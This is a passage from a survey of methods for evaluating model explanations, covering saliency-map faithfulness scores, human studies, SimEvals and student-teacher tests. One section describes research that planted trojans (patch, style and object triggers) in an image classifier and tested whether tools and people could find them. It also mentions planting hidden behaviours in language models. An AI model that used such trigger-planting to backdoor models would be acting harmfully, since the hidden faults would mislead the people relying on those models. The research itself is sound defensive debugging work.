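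The gains were smaller on the second dataset, which contained leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. SmoothGrad and a plain gradient map, which does the same calculation without the noisy copies, both scored 1.13, and Integrated Gradients scored 1.11. The plain gradient map had been one of the weakest on huskies and wolves, at 1.06. Colin and colleagues suggest that such maps look noisy when the classifier uses a large area like snow, but suit fine details such as the veins of a leaf.

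The third dataset contained ImageNet images of kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused. No method helped significantly, and Utility ranged from 0.90 to 1.00.

Colin and colleagues then plotted Utility against deletion for every method and dataset. The relation was weak and, if anything, negative. On both datasets where maps helped, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. The appendix repeats the analysis with insertion and μFidelity, neither of which predicted Utility better than deletion did. μFidelity measures whether removing random groups of pixels changes the output in line with their attributions.

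These results show that the deletion score can be a poor way to choose a method for people to use. They are too few to establish that faithfulness makes maps less useful, since they cover six methods per dataset and only two datasets where any method helped.

The fox results suggest one reason, which is that a heat map can show that the classifier used the ears, but not whether it used their shape, size or colour. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) makes the related criticism that insertion and deletion do not test whether an explanation distinguishes a class from a similar one. Colin and colleagues measured how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked and found high similarity for every method on the foxes. Similarity was usually lower on the other datasets. On leaves, however, the regions highlighted by Integrated Gradients were as similar as any on the foxes, and the method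 still helped people. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) later developed methods that try to identify what the base model detects in a region as well as which regions it uses.

### Marked regions and people's ratings

The box in a localisation score treats every part of an object as equally important. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) tried a more detailed standard. For each image, ten people marked the areas that best represented the object, and the researchers combined their marks into a weighted mask. An animal's face, for example, usually got more weight than its body.

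Researchers scored Grad-CAM maps for 100 images of cats and dogs by how closely each map matched the weighted mask and, separately, a plain outline of the animal. They also asked 200 online workers to rate from 1 to 10 how well the AI explained the object. The ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the weighted-mask scores and 0.27 with the outline scores. The weighted-mask scores therefore predicted people's ratings better, but only moderately well.

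The ratings were also biased. People rated LIME's blocky maps lower than Grad-CAM's smooth ones, a difference that the mask scores did not explain. No one rated any map below 3, although several matched both standards poorly. People were also more critical of maps that missed part of the animal than of maps that highlighted the background. This would be a problem in debugging, because a highlighted background may be the only visible sign of a spurious signal. Since the workers only rated the maps, the study cannot show whether either standard predicts success at a task.

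All three studies explained image classifiers of types from 2014 and 2015, but researchers still use the same scores on newer systems. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single faithfulness score, but acknowledges that such scores can be sensitive to their settings. *Saliency-R1* (2026) applies deletion and insertion to models that give written answers to questions about images. The human results may not carry over to these models, because a user who also reads a written answer may need the heat map to show something different.

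### The case for measuring faithfulness

The weak correlations are a problem for anyone who uses deletion to predict usefulness, but Petsiuk and colleagues proposed it to test whether a map showed the true cause of the classifier's decision. They left people out of the test because people may prefer a map that matches their own reasoning. Even a faithful explanation can be useless. Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of a model's parameters would be entirely faithful, but no one could understand it.

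The opposite failure is more dangerous, because a false explanation can be persuasive. Mohseni and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading explanations significantly increased trust among experts in law and criminal justice, and another in which unfaithful explanations led people to accept wrong predictions. Researchers who measured only trust would have counted these explanations as successes. Tests of performance are less vulnerable to this mistake. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, for instance, a false explanation would tend to lower Utility, because the researchers compared people's answers with the classifier's actual outputs.

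An auditor may need an explanation to be faithful even when no one's performance depends on it. In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must send the applicant an adverse action notice with the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues argue that both the regulations and their purpose require these reasons to reflect the actual basis of the decision. If a model refuses someone mainly because of their postcode, but the notice gives a short credit history as the reason, the applicant may believe it and spend years building up a longer history to little effect. An auditor could find this error by comparing the notice with the model, but not by asking applicants whether they understood the notice.

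This argument justifies measuring faithfulness, but not any particular score. According to Shanklin and colleagues, a score requires three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which responses from the model count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Deletion, for example, removes an image's top-ranked pixels, counts a fall in probability in the explanation's favour, and combines the results as the area under the curve. An auditor has to justify such choices for each case. Tests on models with known faults can help by showing whether a score favours explanations that reveal those faults.

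Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that a US bank proposed for choosing the reasons in its notices. The procedure ranks possible lists of reasons, all of the same length, by their average contribution to the decision, calculated with a variant of the Shapley method behind SHAP. They conclude that the legal setting supports only some of the design choices, and that the procedure's mathematical properties are not enough to settle the rest.

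## Planted faults: what explanations reveal and what people notice

A fault in an ordinary model is hard to use in an experiment because researchers may not know that it exists or what caused it. They can instead plant a fault by training a model on altered data or damaging a finished model, and keep a sound version for comparison. They then produce explanations for both models. If the explanations are the same, nobody could use them to find the fault. If they differ in a way that reveals the fault, researchers can test whether people notice.

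### Which bugs change an explanation

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts bugs into three classes by where they arise. Data contamination is a defect in the training inputs or their labels. Model contamination is a defect in the network's parameters, for example after a programming error resets some of them to random values. Test-time contamination is a problem with the input, such as a photograph of something absent from the training data. The researchers planted four bugs (a spurious background, wrong labels, reset parameters and unfamiliar inputs) and compared the maps from about 15 attribution methods.

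To create the spurious background, the researchers pasted every bird in a set of bird and dog photographs onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network then sorted 97% of empty skies and forests into the matching class, which confirmed that it used the background. The researchers scored each map by comparing it with a mask of where the weight should be, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

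One mask put all the weight on the background and none on the animal. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. Another mask weighted the background by the attribution it received when the animal was absent. Every method scored at least 0.78 against this mask, and one of those SmoothGrad variants scored 0.98. The weighted mask is easier to match, because a method can do so by marking the same few background pixels with and without the animal. But even the scores against the first mask show that most methods put substantial weight on the background.

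The wrong labels were harder to detect. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, then compared explanations of two networks' predictions for the same training image. One network had been trained with the image's correct label and the other with a wrong one. Every method gave similar maps for both networks, with a structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.73 and 0.99. This may be because a map shows only which pixels a network used, and a network can use the same pixels of a dog's face whether it has learned to label the photograph a dog or a bird.

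Methods that rank training examples looked more promising. One small test ranked training images by how much each influenced the model's prediction for that same image. An engineer checking them in that order would have reached a mislabelled one after checking an average of 11% of the set.

To simulate reset parameters, the researchers replaced the weights of an ImageNet classifier with random values, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and several related methods hardly changed when the upper layers were randomised. These methods trace an output back to the pixels using modified rules that make positive contributions dominate. An engineer who relied on them could see a plausible map from a network that could no longer recognise objects.

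To test unfamiliar inputs, the researchers gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on clothing and to others trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet, then compared the explanation maps. The maps often looked alike. With plain gradients, for example, the maps from the clothing and digit networks had an SSIM of 0.70, although their pixel rankings had a correlation of almost exactly 0. A person comparing the maps by eye could easily miss such differences.

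### Judging whether a model is ready to sell

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 54 people through a university mailing list. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. The participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated whether the model was ready to sell on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

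Participants judged five cases: a sound model, a model trained on random labels, a model trained on images in which each breed had a different background, a model whose top layer had been reset, and a sound model applied to breeds that were not in its training data. The maps came from plain gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

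Participants firmly rejected the models with random labels, a reset layer or unfamiliar breeds. The median rating for random labels was 1 or 2 with every kind of map. Participants mostly cited wrong predictions as their reason and rarely mentioned the maps. This was sensible, since someone who recognises a pug can tell that the label "beagle" is wrong without a heat map.

The model with spurious backgrounds was a better test of the maps because the photographs had the same backgrounds as the training images, so its predictions would have revealed little about the fault. The average rating fell from 3.88 for the sound model to 2.35 for the spurious one with plain gradients, and from 3.77 to 1.98 with SmoothGrad. With Integrated Gradients, it rose slightly, from 2.81 to 3.05. Most participants said that the spurious model's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the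 model anyway.

These figures suggest that two kinds of map raised doubts about the spurious model. But every participant saw maps, so the study cannot show how people would have rated the same model from its predictions alone. The researchers also made the label fault much more obvious than in the test of the maps, by randomising all the training labels instead of flipping 10%. They acknowledge that people may rely less on predictions in tasks less familiar to them than recognising dogs.

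### A signal that nobody suspects

An engineer may receive a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays without knowing that it relies on a tag that a hospital adds to its images. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations could alert her. They planted three signals, each in the training images of only one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. For example, when training a model to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, they put the tag on the images of children before puberty. They also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

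To check that a model had learned the signal, they calculated a spurious score:

spurious score = P( f(x + s) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

Here f(x) is the predicted class for an image without the signal, x + s is the same image with the signal added, and j is the class that had the signal in training. If a model assigns 100 untagged X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag changes 90 of those predictions to "pre-puberty", its score is 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

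They then used SSIM to define three measures of an attribution method. The table gives the results for SmoothGrad on hand X-rays.

| Measure | What it compares | Good result | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection | The spurious model's map of an image with the signal, and a mask of the signal | High | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Cause for concern | Both models' maps of an image without the signal | Low | 0.39 | 0.29 |
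| False alarm | Both models' maps of an image with the signal | Low | 0.55 | 0.49 |

When an image contained the tag, the spurious model's map matched the tag's position moderately well. All the attribution methods did badly on the blur. False alarms were a problem even for the visible tag. The normal model's SmoothGrad maps had an SSIM of 0.53 with the tag's mask, although its predictions did not depend on the tag, so an engineer who saw a highlighted tag couldn't conclude that the model was using it. Guided Backpropagation detected the tag best, with a score of 0.81, but also had the highest false-alarm score, at 0.68.

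The cause-for-concern measure simulates the situation of an engineer who has only images without the signal. A high value means that the spurious model's maps look like a normal model's. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that an engineer could not detect an unknown tag from the maps. But the values for every method except Guided Backpropagation were between 0.32 and 0.42, roughly what they elsewhere call weak similarity, so the maps did differ. An engineer with no normal model for comparison may still be unable to use that difference. Comparing two normal models would show how much of it is ordinary variation.

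A spurious signal is harder to find when the engineer doesn't already suspect it. An attribution map can highlight a tag only in an X-ray that has one. On an untagged X-ray, a model that has learned to rely on the tag may really be using the bones, so even a perfectly faithful map would look normal. If she does come across a tagged X-ray, she still has to realise that the tag matters more than the other things the map highlights.

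The study's other two kinds of explanation have the same limitation. Concept activation, or TCAV, measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but the scores for other concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal a problem. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most affect a prediction. It brings up tagged images if the user starts from a tagged image, but she has no particular reason to start with one.

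Discovering concepts automatically could remove the need to suspect a particular signal in advance. Adebayo and colleagues tried this by cutting images into segments and treating each segment as a possible concept. The procedure isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur. They argue that the need for a prior suspicion explains why findings in the literature conflict, since explanations have often succeeded in published demonstrations where researchers already suspected the signal, and struggled when it was unexpected.

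They tested this directly with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. They randomly split the participants into two groups and told only one about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the predictions, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
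|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The spurious model's median rating fell below 3 only among people who had both a warning and TCAV explanations. Without explanations, people gave it a 4 even after a warning, so the predictions alone did not reveal the fault.

Some explanations helped people a little even without a warning. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they rated the spurious model 3, one point lower than the normal one. But 3 is the middle of the scale and would be unlikely to stop a hospital from using the model. People shown influential training images rated both models 3, so the images seem to have made them more cautious without helping them tell the models apart. A low rating also does not prove that a participant had found the signal.

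### An explanation built to give the answer

Real explanations may fail because they contain too little information or because people can't use the information they contain. To separate these causes, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) added an oracle to their experiment in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*. The oracle was an artificial saliency map generated by simple rules to point at the right answer.

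The researchers gave 43 people with some machine-learning experience two tasks. In model selection, participants compared two classifiers meant to detect buses and trains. One had learned from correct labels, and the other from images of cars, vans and trucks labelled as buses or trains, so it actually detected smaller vehicles. Participants chose the model more likely to be right for each of 12 images, then answered three questions about which model a company should deploy. In counterfactual simulation, they saw the correctly trained model's prediction for each of 12 images and judged whether blurring part of the image would change it.

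Participants first studied 32 examples. Some groups saw maps only with these examples, while others also saw maps with the test questions. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Explanation | Model selection | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
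| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without explanations was statistically significant. Im and colleagues made six comparisons for each task, so they required a p-value below 0.0083. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if explanations had no effect. The result closest to this threshold had a p-value of 0.010: people who had SmoothGrad maps throughout the model-selection task were 19 points less accurate than people with no maps.

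Low power is a large part of the reason, since each group had only about six people. The paper's 95% intervals are about ±10 points, which matches a calculation that treats every answer as independent. Answers from the same person tend to resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Even with independent answers, an explanation would have had to change accuracy by roughly 20 points to pass the threshold. The study therefore can't rule out moderate gains, including the oracle's 11-point gain in accuracy in counterfactual simulation.

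But low power doesn't explain why the oracle helped so much less than it could have. In model selection, the difference between the two models' oracle maps always indicated the correct answer. A person who knew the rules could have answered all 12 image questions correctly, and that gain would probably have been large enough to detect. The group that had the oracle throughout scored only 75.6%, so people didn't use most of the information.

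Part of the failure probably came from showing participants the maps without teaching them the oracle's rules, which they had to work out from the 32 examples. Their interpretations varied widely. One person thought that a model looked for "long horizontal smears". Im and colleagues think that people may need more examples to draw firm conclusions. A version of the study that taught the rules first would show how much of the failure came from having to guess them.

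When people saw the maps also affected how they used them. Among those who saw maps only with the examples, 39% mentioned matching test images to similar examples, compared with 6% of those who had maps throughout. People with maps throughout mostly described reading each map and drawing a conclusion from it, which may have distracted them from patterns across images.

The paper says explanations helped people describe the models more accurately, but its figures support this only for the oracle in model selection. In that task, 41.7% of people with the oracle mentioned that one model wrongly responded to cars and other vehicles, compared with 16.7% of people without explanations and 12.5% of people with real saliency maps. In counterfactual simulation, the most important pattern was that blurring never changed a negative prediction. Five of the six people without explanations (83.3%) described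 it, compared with 33.3% of people with the oracle and 12.5% of people with real maps, though the groups were small.

### Trojans, people and an automatic matcher

A trojan is a planted association between a trigger and a wrong output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier. A small patch triggered four of them. For example, a smiley emoji anywhere in a photograph made the network predict "bullfrog". The style of the whole image, such as a jellybean texture, triggered another four. An ordinary object triggered the last four, such as a fork that made the network predict "cicada". The network's accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a normal test would have given little sign of the trojans.

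The researchers first ran 16 attribution methods on images containing the patches and measured how well each method's map matched the patch's position. Most methods did little or no better than a simple program that marks edges without using the network. Only occlusion consistently beat it.

They then tested feature synthesis methods, which don't need an image with the trigger. These methods search for images that push the network towards a chosen class, and the trigger may appear in those images. For each of nine methods, 100 people looked at ten synthesised images per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time. Combining the methods gave the best result, though not by a significant margin. None of the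 methods worked on the style trojans.

Casper and colleagues tested whether a program could replace these 1,000 participants by giving the same questions to CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text or another image. They report that people did better and more consistently than CLIP, and conclude that human trials remain the best standard. They do not calculate how closely CLIP's ranking of the methods agrees with the participants' ranking. They name one set of best methods and one set of worst methods for the experiment as a whole, with variants that generate realistic adversarial patches leading the best set.

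The gap between people and CLIP is also hard to interpret because their scores measure different things. The human score is the share of people who chose the right trigger, while CLIP's score is its confidence in the right trigger. If CLIP always gave the right option 30% and each of the other seven 10%, it would choose correctly every time but score only 30%, whereas people who always chose correctly would score 100%. People also saw all ten images at once, while for most methods the researchers scored CLIP on each image separately and averaged the scores. A researcher choosing between the methods needs to know whether CLIP ranks them well, and a low score doesn't show that it ranks them badly.

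In a later competition, one entry beat the previous best human score of 49%, but style trojans remained hard to find (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*). Entrants also had to identify four secret triggers without a list of options. Two of the five entries found all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

This comes closer to finding an unsuspected fault, but the entrants knew that the network had secret triggers and that each was an ordinary object. Both successful methods also compared the network with a clean one, looking for concepts or confusions that appeared only in the version with trojans. An engineer looking for a natural fault usually has no clean version, and another model trained on the same data may have the same fault.

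### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults are easier to find than natural ones in several ways. Casper and colleagues point out that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so finding them may be much easier than real debugging. Adebayo and colleagues studied only models with a spurious score above 0.85, whereas an ordinary model might use a hospital tag only to settle doubtful cases. They also chose signals with a definite position, because they needed a mask to score the maps. A natural signal may have no position, as with a hip fracture detector they cite that relied on the type of scanner.

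The same work on trojans provides some evidence on natural faults. Casper and colleagues used one of their synthesis methods to search an ordinary classifier for small pictures that would make it confuse one class with a similar one. Adding a cat could make it label an envelope as a carton, and adding a young child could make it label a tandem bicycle as a tricycle. Of the 50,000 pictures the search selected, only 6.9% caused the intended mistake at least half the time. The four planted patches worked 92% to 98% of the time. The comparison is rough because the networks and tests differed, but it suggests that natural weaknesses are usually less reliable than planted ones. The trojans triggered by ordinary objects worked 31% to 43% of the time and may be more realistic than the patches.

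Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. The researchers chose the target classes at random, so general knowledge wouldn't help anyone guess that a fork was linked to the class "cicada". Natural faults often have a reason that people can guess. Someone who knows that wolves are often photographed in snow can guess that a wolf classifier might use the snow, and then test the idea.

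If planted faults were easier in every respect than natural ones, a method that failed on planted faults would probably fail on natural ones too. This reasoning is fairly convincing for the attribution methods that could not beat an edge detector, since they were given images with a visible trigger that worked almost every time. It is weaker for the synthesis methods, whose users had to recognise an arbitrary trigger. Casper and colleagues doubt that failure on their 12 trojans is strong evidence against a tool.

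A method that finds a planted fault may still miss real ones, because its success may depend on a strong association or on having a clean copy. Researchers can reduce this problem by planting mistakes that engineers really make, such as filling in missing ages with the average, or by weakening the fault until the method fails. They have also begun to plant hidden behaviours in language models, where the fault may not be in any part of the input that a mask could cover.

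## Algorithms trained to do the user's task

When researchers plant a fault in a model, they know the right answer to the question they will ask participants, so they can test an algorithm on it before recruiting anyone. Casper and colleagues did this with CLIP, which was not trained on their task. Chen and colleagues instead train a new algorithm for each task, a method they call SimEvals (simulated evaluations).

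### How SimEvals work

The researcher first defines the user's question and a rule that gives the right answer for each case. The question might be whether a lender's model would approve an applicant, and the right answer would be the model's output. The researcher then chooses what participants would see with the question, such as the applicant's data alone or the data with a SHAP value for each feature.

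For each choice, the researcher builds a set of pairs:

(everything a participant would see, the right answer)

A machine-learning model called the agent trains on some of these pairs, and its score is its accuracy on the others. If one agent scores 90% with SHAP values and another scores 70% without them, the values contain useful information that the second agent could not get from the data.

Some earlier automated tests used explanations in a fixed way. In *Anchors*, for instance, the explanations are rules, and Ribeiro and colleagues had a program apply each rule to new cases that met its conditions. A SimEval agent instead learns from the labelled cases how to use an explanation, so researchers don't need to know in advance how it could help.

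When the score is the share of right answers, the agent's accuracy is an estimate of the rational benchmark, but it can be far too low if the agent learns badly. In one test, an agent that added up its representations of 100 SHAP explanations detected a data error in 99.8% of cases. An agent that placed them side by side, which gave it many more parameters to fit, scored 57.9% with the same amount of training data and needed 4.5 times as much to reach 99.5%. A researcher who tried only the side-by-side design might have concluded that SHAP was almost useless for this task.

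### Agents and people on three tasks

Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks. One task, forward simulation, was to predict whether the base model would classify a given adult in census data as having a high income. The human results came from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal.

In counterfactual reasoning, a model priced furniture by height and length, and the question was whether making an item longer would raise its predicted price. The researchers generated the prices with formulas, and in half of these the price peaks at a certain length and falls on either side. Two tables of the same height, one slightly below the peak length and the other equally far above it, would have about the same SHAP value for length because their lengths contribute equally to the price. But lengthening the first would raise its price, while lengthening the second would lower it. LIME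 estimates the slope of the price near each item, so the sign of LIME's weight for length gives the answer almost directly.

The data-error task was to determine whether missing ages in the training data had been replaced with the average age. Each case contained 1,000 census records with the model's predictions and, in most conditions, explanations. People saw the explanations as scatter plots, one for each feature.

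For each of the last two tasks, the researchers recruited 80 online workers, 20 per condition. Each worker practised on 15 cases with feedback and then answered 15 without it. The agents trained on up to 1,000 cases. The table gives accuracy on new cases. The number after each ± sign is the uncertainty in the human average.

| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
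| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
| Data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

The large gaps between explanations also appeared when people did the tasks. In counterfactual reasoning, people given LIME explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group. In the data-error task, people given SHAP or a GAM were significantly more accurate than people given LIME or only the predictions. In forward simulation, Hase and Bansal had found that people did significantly better with LIME than with no explanation (p = 0.014), but not with Anchors (p = 0.234).

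The agents' accuracy levels did not match people's. An agent with SHAP detected every data error, but people with SHAP were right only about two-thirds of the time. The agents' extra practice is unlikely to explain all of this difference. In counterfactual reasoning, an agent with LIME scored 94.5% after training on only 16 cases, about as many as each person had practised on. People's results with LIME varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Chen and colleagues think many people, but not all, learned how to use the weights.

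Small gaps were less reliable. In counterfactual reasoning, the agent was 4.6 points more accurate with SHAP than without an explanation, while people were 7.2 points less accurate. Neither difference was clear enough to show a real effect. But the whole interval for people with SHAP was below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of them may have followed a wrong rule. In a pilot study, the instructions defined the scores more fully, and many participants took a positive score for length to mean that a longer item would cost more, so the researchers shortened the definition. A SimEval could not have revealed this problem, because an agent doesn't read instructions.

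The researchers also simplified the furniture task because people in the pilots struggled when items had three or more features. The human results therefore come from a version designed to suit people, and the agreement might be weaker on a task with 20 features.

### How much the agreement shows

The table's 11 conditions provide only a few independent comparisons. In counterfactual reasoning and the data-error task, the result is essentially a single division between explanations that helped and those that didn't. Forward simulation adds an ordering of three conditions, but their intervals overlap.

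Some of the explanations also nearly stated the answer, as LIME's weights did for the furniture question. In forward simulation, participants and agents with LIME saw both the weights and the prediction of the simplified model that LIME fits to the base model. When the agent had only the weights, its accuracy with 1,000 training cases fell from 100% to 96.3%. The experiments therefore show that an agent can distinguish an explanation that nearly gives the answer from one that doesn't, but they provide little evidence that it could correctly rank two moderately useful explanations.

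Chen and colleagues also trained agents to recognise a dog classifier with random labels, a task people had done in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. An agent that saw each image and the predicted breed was over 95% accurate, while agents that saw saliency maps scored between 50% and 65%. The people in the earlier study had also relied mostly on the predictions.

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes another case where SimEvals agreed with results from people, this time in a real application. Fraud analysts made no better decisions with LIME, SHAP or a third method than with the model's score alone, and SimEvals gave a similarly negative result. This agreement is weaker support for SimEvals than it may seem, because the analysts and the agent both had the details of each transaction. By Proposition 1, a good agent should then benefit little from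 explanations, whether or not it resembles a fraud analyst.

An agent can also use an explanation well even if it would mislead people. If a faulty program reversed the sign of every LIME weight, an agent would learn from its training cases to reverse them back and would be as accurate as before, while a person who trusted the weights would get most answers wrong. Chen and colleagues recommend checking separately that explanations are faithful and that they stay stable when the program runs again.

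### The data error and the data scientists

Unlike the other two tasks, the missing-ages error comes from a study of whether data scientists would notice a problem that nobody had pointed out. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a census dataset, a trained model, and plots from either a GAM or SHAP. They had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predictions jump at 38. They then asked the participants about the relationship between age and income.

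Four of the 11 noticed something wrong. The researchers counted any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing as noticing, so these four may not have worked out the cause. One participant saw that age 38 had the strongest effect and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants found only about 2.5 of the six planted issues on average, but rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

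Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names in some plots so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but not significantly less willing to deploy it. Participants who used a GAM read the plots more accurately than those who used SHAP. Understanding was shallow in both groups, and only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe the score in the plots of single predictions.

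The data-error task that Chen and colleagues built from this study is easier than the original. They planted the error in 30% of the relevant records instead of 10%, because this made their plots look more like the published ones. At 10%, the agent's average accuracy with SHAP fell from 100% to 82.3% and varied greatly between runs. They also told participants that some of the models had a bug and gave them feedback on 15 practice cases. A participant could learn to recognise a spike in a plot as a sign of a bug without understanding what caused it. The data scientists in the original study had to notice the spike without such training and realise that it came from an error in the data, not from a real pattern among 38-year-olds.

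Unlike the study of data scientists, the online study has a group that saw only the model's predictions, so it can show how much the explanations added, at least for people who have learned to recognise the error. An agent trained on labelled examples has also learned to recognise it. The agent's perfect score with SHAP shows that the error can be detected from the explanations, but an engineer who doesn't suspect an error may still miss it, as most of the data scientists did.

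### Students that imitate a teacher

LIME's simplified model nearly reveals the answer in forward simulation. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, avoid this as Colin and colleagues do, by removing the explanations before the test. They compare the base model to a university admissions committee. A student studies past applications and their outcomes, some with the committee's reasons, and then predicts the outcomes of new applications without seeing any reasons. Good reasons should help the student learn how the committee decides.

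The base model is the teacher, and the student is another machine-learning model that trains to imitate it. The value of an explanation method is

value = A(student trained with explanations) − A(student trained without them)

where A is the share of new cases on which the student's output matches the teacher's. The right answer is always what the teacher would say, even when the teacher is wrong.

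The main experiment used a teacher that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Each explanation marked the 10% of words that a method ranked as most important. Students learned from these marks in one of two ways. Attention regularisation pushes a student to give more weight to the marked words. Multitask learning trains it to predict both the teacher's output and which words are marked.

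With attention regularisation and 2,000 training reviews, one student matched the teacher on 92.6% of new reviews when trained without explanations. Explanations based on the teacher's own attention weights, which control how it combines information from different words, raised this to 95.2%. Integrated Gradients raised it to 93.6%, and LIME left it at 92.6%. A trick explanation marked the first words of a review if the teacher's output was positive and the next words if it was negative. This would have given away every answer if the student had seen it during the test, but the student saw explanations only during training, and the match fell to 88.3%.

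Attention explanations worked best, or nearly so, even for students without any attention mechanism, so their advantage wasn't limited to students that learn through attention. Other parts of the ranking changed more between students. The average correlation between rankings was 0.52 across all pairs of student designs and learning methods. Pruthi and colleagues therefore recommend averaging over a varied set of students. LIME did little for most students but ranked first on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so choosing by those faithfulness scores would have favored a different method.

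The researchers then ran a similar test on 30 crowdworkers, split into three groups. Each person studied 40 reviews with explanations, then predicted the teacher's output for 20 more without them. Accuracy was 69% with attention explanations, 68% with LIME and 75% with randomly marked words. None of the differences was statistically significant. With about ten people per group, the study may have been too small to detect a real benefit, but its results don't support the ranking from the automated students.

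The test leaves out most of what is particular to a human reader. A student model can adjust millions of parameters over thousands of reviews, while each crowdworker saw 40 explained reviews and already had opinions about films. The test also measures only imitation. A student could perfectly copy a teacher's reliance on a spurious signal, and its score would not show an engineer that the signal was spurious. A doctor who gets an explanation with each prediction also uses it differently from a student model, which learns from explanations and must then imitate the teacher without them.

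These omissions matter more if researchers use the test to design explanations. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) builds on the framework to optimise explanations for teaching a student model, and those explanations may suit that student better than they suit people. Automated tests of imitation can also disagree with each other. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared student-teacher scores with scores from a judge-based test for question-answering models. For attributions put into sentences with a template, the correlation was weak or negative, so higher scores from the judge often didn't come with higher student-teacher scores.

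### A listener who sees only part of the map

*Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026) simulates the reader's situation in more detail. Its explanations are directions to a hidden treasure, not descriptions of a model. Fifty people saw complete maps of 24 small grid worlds and wrote 1,200 messages for a partner who would see only the squares nearby.

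To score a message, a language model first translates it into preferences for certain moves and a map of which squares look promising. A planning program then uses this guidance to search for the treasure, with only a local view. If the guidance fails, the program asks the language model for a new translation. The score combines the results of several attempts:

U = −α · replanning − β · path length + γ · success

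Replanning is the average number of requests for a translation, path length is the length of the shortest successful path, and success is the share of attempts that reach the treasure. The weights α, β and γ determine how much each part counts.

Zhou and colleagues used these scores to choose a good, a medium and a bad message for each map. Fifty people saw the complete maps and rated how helpful the messages were. Another 150 people searched for the treasure with one message per map, and 50 searched without any. Each step up in quality, from bad to medium or from medium to good, raised the average rating by about 18 points and shortened the average path by 3.65 squares (95% interval 3.00 to 4.25). Across all three qualities, having a message shortened the average path by 7.7 squares, though the benefit varied between maps.

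This is better evidence of ranking ability than the SimEvals comparisons, because it covers 72 messages and three levels of quality. It also measures what people did as well as what they thought of the messages. But directions have an obvious use, and the results may not carry over to SHAP values, which people often don't know how to act on.

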